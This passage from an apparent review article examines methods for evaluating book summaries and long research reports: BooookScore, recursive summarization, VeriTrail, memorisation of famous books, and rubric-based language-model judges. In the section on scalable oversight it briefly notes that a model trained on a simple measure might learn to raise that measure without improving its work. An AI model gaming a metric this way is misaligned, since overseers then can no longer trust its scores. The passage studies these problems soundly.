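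| Missing detail about an event | "What happened to Caeli?" | 4.25 | 2.27 |
| Missing reason | "Why would Callista know something about the investigation?" | 2.75 | 1.21 |
| Sudden jump | "Why the shift to Thea's perspective?" | 2.23 | 1.56 |
| Repetition | "Why does the same information appear twice?" | 2.12 | 1.18 |
| Unimportant detail | "What is the significance of this incident?" | 1.42 | 1.03 |
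| Contradiction | "how can a mother and son marry?" | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Unclear language | Why does the sentence begin with "Despite"? | 0.82 | 0.71 |

Most of the questions concern missing context, so this method can detect omissions, but only those that leave a gap in the summary. A reader will ask about a mysterious man whom the summary mentions, but not about a subplot that it leaves out completely.

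Chang and colleagues then automated the procedure. GPT-4 receives the whole summary and one sentence from it at a time, along with definitions of the eight errors and 42 annotated example sentences. It either reports no confusion or writes a question and names the type of error. The score is:

BooookScore = number of sentences with no error / total number of sentences

A summary with 40 sentences, five of them confusing, would score 35/40, or 0.875. Every confusing sentence counts the same, whether the problem is an awkward word or a contradiction in the plot.

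To check GPT-4's annotations, the researchers showed people the highlighted passages and questions and asked whether they agreed that the passages were confusing. People agreed with 78.2% of GPT-4's annotations and 79.7% of those by other people. Average scores were also close. The updated summaries scored 82.1 out of 100 with human annotations and 82.4 with GPT-4's, while the merged summaries scored 89.4 with human annotations and 90.8 with GPT-4's.

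This is good evidence that GPT-4's annotations were about as acceptable to people as human ones. But someone who hadn't been confused by a passage may still accept a question about it once they have read the question. The researchers also measured only precision, and didn't check how many confusing passages GPT-4 missed, because that would have required several people to annotate each summary. The averages could match even if GPT-4 and people flagged different sentences, and GPT-4 did flag more omissions but fewer repetitions and language errors.

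The more serious limitation is that a coherent summary can still be false. BooookScore never uses the book, so it would give the same score to an equally coherent summary of a different one. Claude 2 scored about 90 with both methods, among the best results in the study, when it was given up to 88,000 tokens at a time. Yet with that input size, its summary of *A History of Burning*, a novel about several generations of a family, left out the entire story of the first generation. Another Claude 2 summary of the novel gave one character the wrong mother. Someone who hadn't read the novel would have no reason to question either summary.

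Vague writing can also improve a summary's score. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 often added sentences about the resilience of the characters or the complexities of life, which tell the reader very little but probably raise few questions. More detailed summaries give readers more to be confused about. When the proofreaders compared updated and merged summaries of the same books, they preferred the updated ones for detail by 83% to 11% and the merged ones for structure by 59% to 35%. Overall, they preferred the merged ones by only 54% to 44%, so some proofreaders evidently preferred a more detailed summary even when it was less coherent.

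### Splitting the book

Wu and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the whole task small enough for people to check. Their system, built on GPT-3, could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, so it summarized books recursively:

1. A program cuts the book into short passages, and the model summarizes each one.
2. The program joins the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and the model summarizes the result.
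3. The process repeats until one summary of the whole book remains.

At each step, the model also received earlier summaries from the same level, to provide some context.

People trained the model by writing example summaries and choosing the better of two summaries it had produced. They compared each summary only with its direct input, which was a passage from the book at the first level and a set of summaries at higher levels. Evaluators at the higher levels did not look at the book.

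If each round of summarizing makes the text ten times shorter, a book of 150,000 words becomes 15,000 words of summaries, then 1,500 and finally 150. The evaluator of the final summary reads 1,500 words instead of 150,000. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting training data from people who had read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The researchers were mainly interested in scalable oversight, the problem of giving useful feedback on tasks that people can't easily check. To train a model with human feedback, developers need people who can tell which of its outputs are better. This is easy enough for a summary of one page but very hard for a summary of an entire field of research. Developers could instead use a simpler measure, such as how often the words relate to the topic, but the model might then learn to raise that measure without writing a better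 summary.

Wu and colleagues propose dividing a difficult task into parts until people can judge each part, and having models do the lower-level work that people need to judge the higher levels. For example, a report on ways to limit climate change could start with a request for a list of the most promising measures, which could lead to narrower questions, such as how much reducing food waste would help. The researchers consider this kind of method important for keeping AI systems in line with human values as the systems take on more consequential work. Novels make a good test because people can still read them and check whether the method worked.

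### The test on whole books

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the model had seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and then rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The two readers agreed on which of two model-written summaries was better nearly 80% of the time.

This is far higher than the 55% agreement between experts on research reports in Hwang and colleagues' study. It probably helped that the evaluators had read the book and written a summary of it. But the models differed widely in size and training, which makes it easier to agree on the better summary, so the two figures don't show how much the reading contributed.

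The best model's summaries were still much worse than the human ones on average. Just over 5% of the model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, and over 15% scored 5. Ratings of the full-book summaries were significantly lower than ratings of any of the separate steps, so evaluators could approve of nearly every step and still end up with a poor summary.

Errors compound when a book is summarized in rounds, with each round summarizing the previous round's summaries. Suppose 95% of the statements in each summary are faithful to its direct input. After three rounds, only about 86% would be faithful to the book (0.95³), assuming that later rounds neither correct errors nor drop false statements more often than true ones. Evaluators who compare each summary only with its direct input would still report 95% at every level, because a false statement carried over from an earlier summary matches that input.

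Evaluators cannot detect some errors even at the first level. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. An evaluator who saw only that passage could easily have made the same mistake.

Splitting a book can also lose themes that develop gradually. Love or resentment may build up through many small details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary, so every chapter summary could be reasonable and together they could still leave out one of the book's main themes. Mysteries cause a similar problem, because the importance of an early detail may only become clear at the end. The final summaries also tended to read like lists of events.

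Wu and colleagues suggest that a model could learn how to divide a task instead of following a fixed procedure, but they doubt this would solve every problem. The method is most promising for tasks whose parts people can judge separately, and it is unclear how many important tasks are like that.

### Tracing claims back to the book

Recursive summarization has the practical advantage of leaving a record of its intermediate steps. VeriTrail, a program by Metropolitansky and Larson, uses this record to check claims. It takes a claim from the final summary and looks for relevant sentences in the summaries used to write it. A language model judges whether these sentences support the claim. VeriTrail then repeats the process on the texts these sentences summarize. It stops when it has checked the relevant passages of the book, or when it has found the claim unsupported a set number of times in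 a row.

Using GPT-4o, the program did much better than models that received the whole book at once:

| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini with the whole book | 17.7% | 68.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the whole book | 31.2% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o with 15 passages found by search | 69.8% | 39.6% |
| VeriTrail, stopping after one rejection | 86.5% | 44.1% |
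| VeriTrail, stopping after three in a row | 70.8% | 75.6% |

The comparison mixes different models, but the program also beat the search method when both used GPT-4o. The program can also help a developer find the step where an error probably arose. If an intermediate summary supports a claim but the texts it summarizes don't, the error probably entered in that summary. The program might miss the error about the marriage proposal, though, because the passage by itself supports either reading.

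Many current models can process a whole novel at once and leave no intermediate summaries to trace, but an evaluator can still split the book for checking. In *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025) divided each of 16 recent novels into sections of 4,000 tokens. GPT-4o listed the main theme, supporting points and details of each section, then wrote questions about it. The models under test received the whole novel and answered the questions, and GPT-4o compared their answers with the relevant section and its list of facts.

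The lists make it possible to measure omissions. Models had the most trouble with fine details. Deng and colleagues report that the automatic evaluation had over 90% agreement with experts and cost as little as a twenty-fifth as much as an existing automatic method.

They also argue that people who judge summaries from memory can verify only surface-level content. This concern is reasonable for small details, but it doesn't fit *FABLES* well, since those readers had the text in front of them and quoted evidence for 3,051 of the 3,158 claims. When an evaluator checks an answer against only one section, the answer may correctly use information from another chapter that the evaluator will not see. The lists also describe sections, so a theme that develops gradually across the novel may not appear on any of them.

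### Books that models remember

Famous books are convenient for these tests because many people have read them, but language models have usually been trained on them too, along with study guides, reviews and summaries. A model can then produce a good summary without making much use of the text it receives. When Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the first few words of several reference summaries from BookSum, it completed them. High scores on such books may therefore be poor evidence of how well a model would summarize a new one.

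In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize 25 classics both from memory and from the full text. Each model wrote five summaries of each book from its title and author alone, and five from the text, with instructions not to use prior knowledge. The same two models then judged which summary in each of the 25 possible pairs was more complete. A book's score could range from −25, if the judge always preferred the summary written from the text, to 25, if it always preferred the one written from memory.

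On average, summaries written from the text won with every combination of writer and judge, but summaries written from memory did better for some books. They won in most tests of *Ulysses* and scored above 20 for some combinations on *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the longest book. On *The Divine Comedy* and *Hamlet*, they scored between 19 and 25 when Gemini was the writer, but between −25 and −3 when GPT-4.1 was. Some of Gemini's summaries of *The Divine Comedy* from the text were incomplete, which helps to explain the result for that book.

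The scores warrant some caution because the judges saw only the two summaries and may have rewarded invented events as extra detail. The prompt also placed the summary written from memory first, so a judge that favoured the first position would have favoured that summary. Fu and colleagues read some of the summaries of these four books themselves and generally agreed with the judges, but they did not have people rate the full set.

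The experiment also doesn't completely separate reading from memory. A prompt can't erase what a model learned about *Hamlet* in training, so some of the summaries written from the text may also have drawn on memory. Still, if a model that hasn't received the book can sometimes write a better summary than one that has, a good summary of a classic is poor evidence that the model can read long texts.

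Memory can affect questions about novels even more. For *SagaScale*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2026) generated 11,584 questions about 103 English and Chinese novels. They filtered out wrong and unusual questions, as well as every question that at least one of four leading 2025 models could answer without the book. Only 1,124 questions remained, and the check for memory accounted for most of the removals. Some of the removed questions may have been easy to guess. On the remaining questions, no model got more than 11.7% right without the text, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 79.6% right with it.

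*CLIPPER* (2025) tested models on pairs of true and subtly false claims about 479 older books. It found that possible exposure to the books in training did not affect the performance of the models it used for comparison. A model that remembers the plot of a famous novel may be able to summarize it but still not notice that a claim has changed one detail.

A checker's memory of a book can distort results, just as a writer's can. The English part of *LongNovel* uses chapters from BookSum, so some models may have recognized errors there from memory rather than by reading the text. New books reduce this risk only temporarily. The novels in *FABLES* were new to the models of early 2024, but later models may have trained on them or on reviews of them. Every checker is therefore worth testing without the book first. GPT-4 Turbo did no better on the false claims than a program that rejected everything,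 so memory probably gave it little help.

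## Scoring long reports with rubrics and language-model judges

Checking claims or chapters one at a time doesn't show whether a research report answers its question, analyses the evidence well and is coherent. To assess these qualities, researchers increasingly use a model judge to read and score the entire report, mainly because it is cheaper than an expert. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *DEER*, put the average cost of evaluating a research report at $0.50 to $1, including checks on its sources. At the rates Hwang and colleagues paid, an expert's time for comparing three reports cost about $25.

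### How a model judge works

The procedure is usually as follows:

1. A program puts the original request, the judging instructions and the report into one prompt.
2. The judge writes a verdict in a fixed format, often with reasons. The verdict may be a score, a choice between two reports or a ranking of several.
3. The program extracts the verdict and, if there are several scores, combines them.
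4. When comparing two reports, the program often repeats the test with the reports in the opposite order, because the order can affect the judge's choice.

The instructions make a large difference. Chen and colleagues compare four settings:

| Setting | What the judge receives besides the request and the report |
|---|---|
| Bare prompt | Nothing more, so it has to decide for itself what makes a report good |
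| Rubric | A list of criteria |
| Reference | A correct answer, an expert's report or other evidence to compare with |
| Rubric and reference | Both |

Asking for one overall score works badly. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) asked language-model judges to rate reports from 0 to 10 and described what each score meant. The ratings agreed with people less than 60% of the time on every quality tested, even with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges. Their conference slides give a figure below 50% for ratings from 1 to 5. It is unclear what counted as agreement. Matching a person's exact score is much harder than choosing the better of two reports, so these figures don't mean that the judges did worse than chance. The judges' written reasons show that once a judge had formed a good overall impression, it rarely went on to look for problems.

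### Turning a vague criterion into specific items

"Is the report well presented?" is a vague question. Wang and colleagues replace it with ten yes-or-no questions, including these four:

- Is the structure clear, coherent and logically ordered?
- Is the report free of grammar and spelling errors?
- Does every citation in the text have an entry in the reference list?
- Do the citation numbers run without gaps or duplicates?

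A report that passes seven of the ten items scores 70. The judge now has to look for particular faults, and a developer can see which ones it found. But the choice of items also changes what the score means. Six of the ten concern citations, so the score for presentation largely measures how tidy the citations are. A confusing structure lowers the score no more than a skipped citation number does, and a single typo in a 10,000-word report is enough to fail the grammar item.

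Weights can reduce this problem. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, give each item a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. They also show how three people in turn improved a criterion for a report on whether social media does more good than harm:

| Version | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| First | "Did it talk about different stuff like politics?" | 1 |
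| Revised | The report identifies a few key areas that social media affects | 5 |
| Final | The report identifies at least five areas of society, such as mental health, relationships and politics | 5 |

Evaluators could easily disagree about whether a report covers "a few key areas", but requiring "at least five" leaves less room for interpretation. However, a thorough report on four areas then fails, even though a report with one line on each of five passes.

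The judge marks each item as satisfied (1), partly satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). The score is:

score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

In one of the paper's examples, the three rubric items have weights of 5, 3 and −4. The report satisfies the first item, misses the second and partly commits the fault described in the third, so it scores (5 + 0 − 2) / 8 = 0.375. When the researchers allow only yes-or-no verdicts, they count "partly satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes the penalty and raises the score to 5/8, or 0.625. Yes-or-no grading therefore removes both the credit for partial merits and the penalty for partial faults.

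### Results on LongJudgeBench

Chen and colleagues tested the four settings on LongJudgeBench, a collection of six datasets with human judgements. The texts being judged average about 9,250 tokens, compared with fewer than 500 in earlier tests of model judges. For example, three experts scored each report in a dataset of research reports, and eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared the medical reviews.

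For most datasets, accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge and the human raters agreed. For the reasoning answers, it is the share that the judge correctly labelled right or wrong. The table averages results from eight judges: Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6.

| What the judge assessed | Bare prompt | Rubric | Reference | Both |
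|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports in plain text | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports with tables, figures and layout | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Content of scientific surveys | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Correctness of answers with long reasoning | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |
| Insight of medical reviews | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |

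Chen and colleagues compare the results with a random baseline of 50%, which doesn't suit every row because a tie is a third possible outcome. A judge that gives two reports the same score is wrong unless the people also tied them. They also count a run as wrong if the prompt was too long for the judge or the judge refused to answer.

This makes some low accuracies hard to interpret. With both a rubric and a reference, GPT-5.2 judged the structure of surveys correctly on only 15% of pairs, while a judge that ranked them at random without ties would be correct on about half. Its rankings had almost no correlation with the experts' (−0.04), so most of its misses were probably ties or failed runs. On the surveys' content, its accuracy was 20% and the correlation was −0.40, so those rankings did tend to run opposite to the experts'.

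The rubric helped most with plain-text research reports, where it raised the accuracy of all eight judges. The experts had scored these reports on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well they followed instructions. Part of the gain probably came from directing the judges to the same qualities.

But the rubric also lowered the accuracy of all eight judges on the content of surveys and the insight of medical reviews. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps a judge working through a list gives credit for including a topic, while the experts cared more about whether the discussion was correct or insightful.

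Chen and colleagues find that a reference raises average accuracy more than a rubric does, mainly because judging the reasoning answers means deciding whether they match the reference. For long reports and surveys, the rubric was slightly more useful. Without the reasoning dataset and creative writing, which had no references, average accuracy is 52% with a bare prompt, 54% with a reference, 56% with a rubric and 54% with both.

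Adding both a reference and a rubric did not combine their benefits, and on the structure of surveys it was worse than a bare prompt. The judge had to rank four surveys at once, which together average about 115,000 tokens, so the longer prompt may have exceeded some judges' input limits.

Length only partly explains the difficulty. With bare prompts, the accuracy of four of the stronger judges generally fell with length for surveys, reasoning answers and the research reports with layout, but not for creative writing. The medical reviews showed no clear pattern. Extended reasoning didn't reliably help, and it lowered Qwen3-32B's average accuracy from 58% to 53%.

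Stronger models have come out since and may do better. The more recent studies of situation reports and machine-generated research described below use newer judges but much smaller sets of human judgements.

### Who writes the criteria

People wrote all 2,593 items in ResearchRubrics, which has 101 tasks with 20 to 43 items each. The paper calls the writers experts, but this means people with a strong technical background who knew the topic, not necessarily specialists in it. DEER applies the same 101 items to every report and adds guidance from specialists for each task. For LiveResearchBench, GPT-5 drafted the checklists on coverage and experts corrected them. The three projects also compared their judges with people in very different ways:

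| Benchmark | Who wrote the criteria | Comparison with people | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchRubrics | People | Verdicts on single items | F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 |
| DEER | Experts | Ratings of 45 reports | Correlation of 0.75 |
| LiveResearchBench | GPT-5 and experts, for coverage | Experts' preferences among the judges' verdicts | 100% for coverage |

It would be a mistake to rank the benchmarks by the last column.

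In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues compared nine people's verdicts on the rubric items for 303 reports with those of three judges: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average F1 across labels was 0.72 to 0.76 with yes-or-no verdicts, and 0.53 to 0.57 when "partly satisfied" was also allowed. The researchers conclude that partial credit makes verdicts more ambiguous. It probably does, but much of the gap comes from having an extra label, since random verdicts on equally common labels would score about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three.

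They also tested the wording of the items. Adding short examples raised agreement on yes-or-no verdicts by 1 to 3 points. Having a language model expand and rephrase the items lowered agreement by about 20 points, to between 0.51 and 0.56. They take this as evidence that automatic expansion can't replace expert writing. But if people had marked the reports using the original items, even a perfect judge would disagree with them whenever the new wording changed what an item required. The result shows that rewriting changed what the items measured, but it leaves open whether a model could write good items from scratch.

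The comparison also covers only individual rubric items. A judge could agree with people on every item and still give a higher total to the report they like less, if the items or their weights don't reflect what matters to readers.

**DEER.** Han and colleagues drew their criteria from 80 existing standards in 20 fields, including guidelines for medical trials and legal citation. The judge scores each item from 1 to 10. The extra guidance lists the content that an adequate report on the particular question must include. One specialist writes it and another reviews it. The researchers added these parts one at a time and compared five model judges with two experts per report:

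| Instructions | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on pairs | Agreement between judges (Krippendorff's alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality only | 0.64 | 66% | 0.46 |
| Broad qualities added | 0.67 | 80% | 0.32 |
| Detailed items added | 0.62 | 78% | 0.33 |
| Guidance for each task added | 0.75 | 84% | 0.55 |
| One expert compared with the other | 0.81 | 79% | – |

The detailed items did not improve agreement with the experts. The small fall from 0.67 to 0.62 could be chance, since there were only 45 reports. The items may still help identify what is wrong with a report, but the clearest improvement came from telling the judge what a good answer to the particular question contains. Han and colleagues did not test this guidance without the detailed items, so a few broad qualities plus the guidance might have worked just as well.

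LiveResearchBench's figures of 98.3% for presentation and 100% for coverage are much weaker evidence of agreement between experts and model judges than they seem. An expert first judged each item alone, then read the verdicts and reasons of three model judges and chose the ones they preferred. The figures are the share of cases in which the expert preferred GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or both. Hwang and colleagues found that experts often give up their own answer after seeing a model's.

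Counting a success whenever either of two judges is right also raises the figure. If each judge is right on 80% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent, at least one is right on 96% (1 − 0.2²). But the benchmark averages the two judges' scores, so when only one judge is right, its verdict gets only half the weight.

For contradictions and missing citations, the judges list the problems they find, and the score falls as the number rises. Experts confirmed 82% of 128 contradictions and 86% of 128 citation problems. Wang and colleagues suggest that agreement on the final scores would be even higher, because the score drops only once for every two problems. But the experts checked only the problems the judges had reported. If a judge finds two real contradictions and misses ten, its list will be correct but the score will be much too high. The scoring also ignores length, so six contradictions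 lower the score of a 1,000-word report by the same amount as that of a 10,000-word one.

### Reports that only look complete

Language-model judges can overrate long reports that are on roughly the right subject. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, covered the software and its commands in detail but gave only a few sentences to the orientation problem. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26 out of 10, while people gave it 5.87. In another example, a 14,000-token report mostly described a different technology from the one the user had asked about. The judge failed to distinguish the two and gave the report 8.85, while people gave it 5.37.

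*Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (Kumar, 2026) found a similar problem with humanitarian situation reports, which tell aid organizations about needs, actions and gaps after a disaster. The study compared 121 professional reports with 261 that language models had written from social media posts. Judges checked each report for 15 kinds of information, such as casualties, shelter and access to the affected area, and scored each item 1 if present, 0.5 if partly present and 0 if absent. The average was the completeness score.

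For Cyclone Idai, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the best group of machine-written reports an average score of 0.827 and the professional reports 0.821. The difference is far too small to be meaningful, and the other three judges scored the professional reports higher. But the machine-written reports for the three main disasters contained only 5% to 11% of the figures in official reports from the same day. Most of the missing figures had never appeared in the posts. A judge that checks whether a report discusses casualties will not detect that the official number is missing.

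The input limit also affected the comparison, because the program gave the judges only the first 20,000 characters of each report. This cut short more than half of the professional reports on the main disasters. When Kumar had Gemini read 12 of these in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machine-written reports' apparent lead.

To check the judges, Kumar marked 100 items from the Idai reports without seeing their verdicts. The study had set a minimum agreement of 0.7 in advance, but hadn't said clearly whether this meant raw agreement or kappa:

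| Judge | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.91 | 0.80 |

All four judges pass on raw agreement, but only Gemini passes on kappa. Kappa is the better test here because Kumar gave 72 of the 100 items the same label, and a program that always chose that label would pass on raw agreement.

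Even Gemini's pass is uncertain. With 100 items, the 95% confidence interval for its kappa runs from about 0.67 to 0.92. The only human evaluator was the study's author, who had also approved the list of 15 kinds of information, and all the items came from one disaster. Testing a judge on one kind of text may also not be enough. GPT-5.6 Luna's kappa was 0.76 on professional reports but 0.47 on machine-written ones, so a developer who had tested it only on human writing would have trusted it too much.

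The order of the candidates can also change a verdict. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of paired creative texts, GPT-4o-mini contradicted its first verdict on 79% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 62% and Kimi-K2.6 on 11%. Averaging the two orders gives half credit for each contradictory pair. If the judges never declared a tie, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's overall accuracy of 58% therefore means it was right on about 72% of the pairs where it chose the same text twice. On the same assumption, the figure for Kimi-K2.6 is only about 57%, so a consistent judge is not necessarily accurate. Judging each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory verdicts would make DeepSeek-V4-Flash's remaining verdicts more accurate, but would leave most pairs undecided.

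### Testing judges against people who disagree

Researchers use model judges partly because human evaluation is slow and inconsistent, but they test the judges by comparing them with people. This is circular, because when a judge and a person disagree, the comparison doesn't show which is wrong.

In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to address this by also measuring how often experts agreed with each other. An automated system had developed research ideas, run experiments and written reports on them. The researchers recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. Each person compared one pair of reports, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. GPT-5.5 judged the same pairs by the same criteria.

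The judge agreed with individual experts on 68% of judgements, while two experts agreed with each other on only 58%. The judge matched the majority on eight of the ten pairs. Artiles and colleagues conclude that the judge follows expert consensus more closely than a typical expert does.

A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other because it may make fewer random mistakes. If one report in each pair really is better and experts make mistakes independently, as in the calculation for Xu and colleagues' experts, then 58% agreement between experts means each picks the better report 70% of the time. A perfect judge would then match an individual expert only 70% of the time, so 68% agreement would be close to the best possible. The same reasoning may explain why DEER's judges agreed with experts on 84% of pairs while the experts agreed with each other on 79%.

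Ten pairs are too few to show that the judge is this good, however. If the judge picks the better report with probability q, it matches an individual expert with this probability:

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

An agreement of 68% implies that q is 0.95. But the 95% confidence interval for the agreement runs from 54% to 80%, which includes the 58% agreement between experts. At 54%, q would be 0.60, while the top of the interval is higher than a perfect judge could reach under these assumptions. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a judge that is always right to one that is wrong 40% of the time. Matching the majority on eight of ten pairs is not conclusive either, since someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

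More experts per pair would give a clearer majority on those ten pairs, but Artiles and colleagues would need more pairs to learn how well the judge does on other reports.

Larger samples would not remove the circularity, because experts can share mistakes, such as not reading to the end. If they all miss a serious error, a judge that also misses it will agree with them more than one that finds it. A developer who picks the judge with the highest agreement would then pick the one that misses the same errors as the experts.

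One remedy is to test judges on questions whose answers are already known, as *DeepFact* did by planting errors in claims. A similar test for whole reports could add a contradiction or remove an essential section, then check whether the score falls. This would show whether a judge detects particular faults, but not whether it can tell which of two sound reports has the better analysis, because that comparison has no known correct answer.
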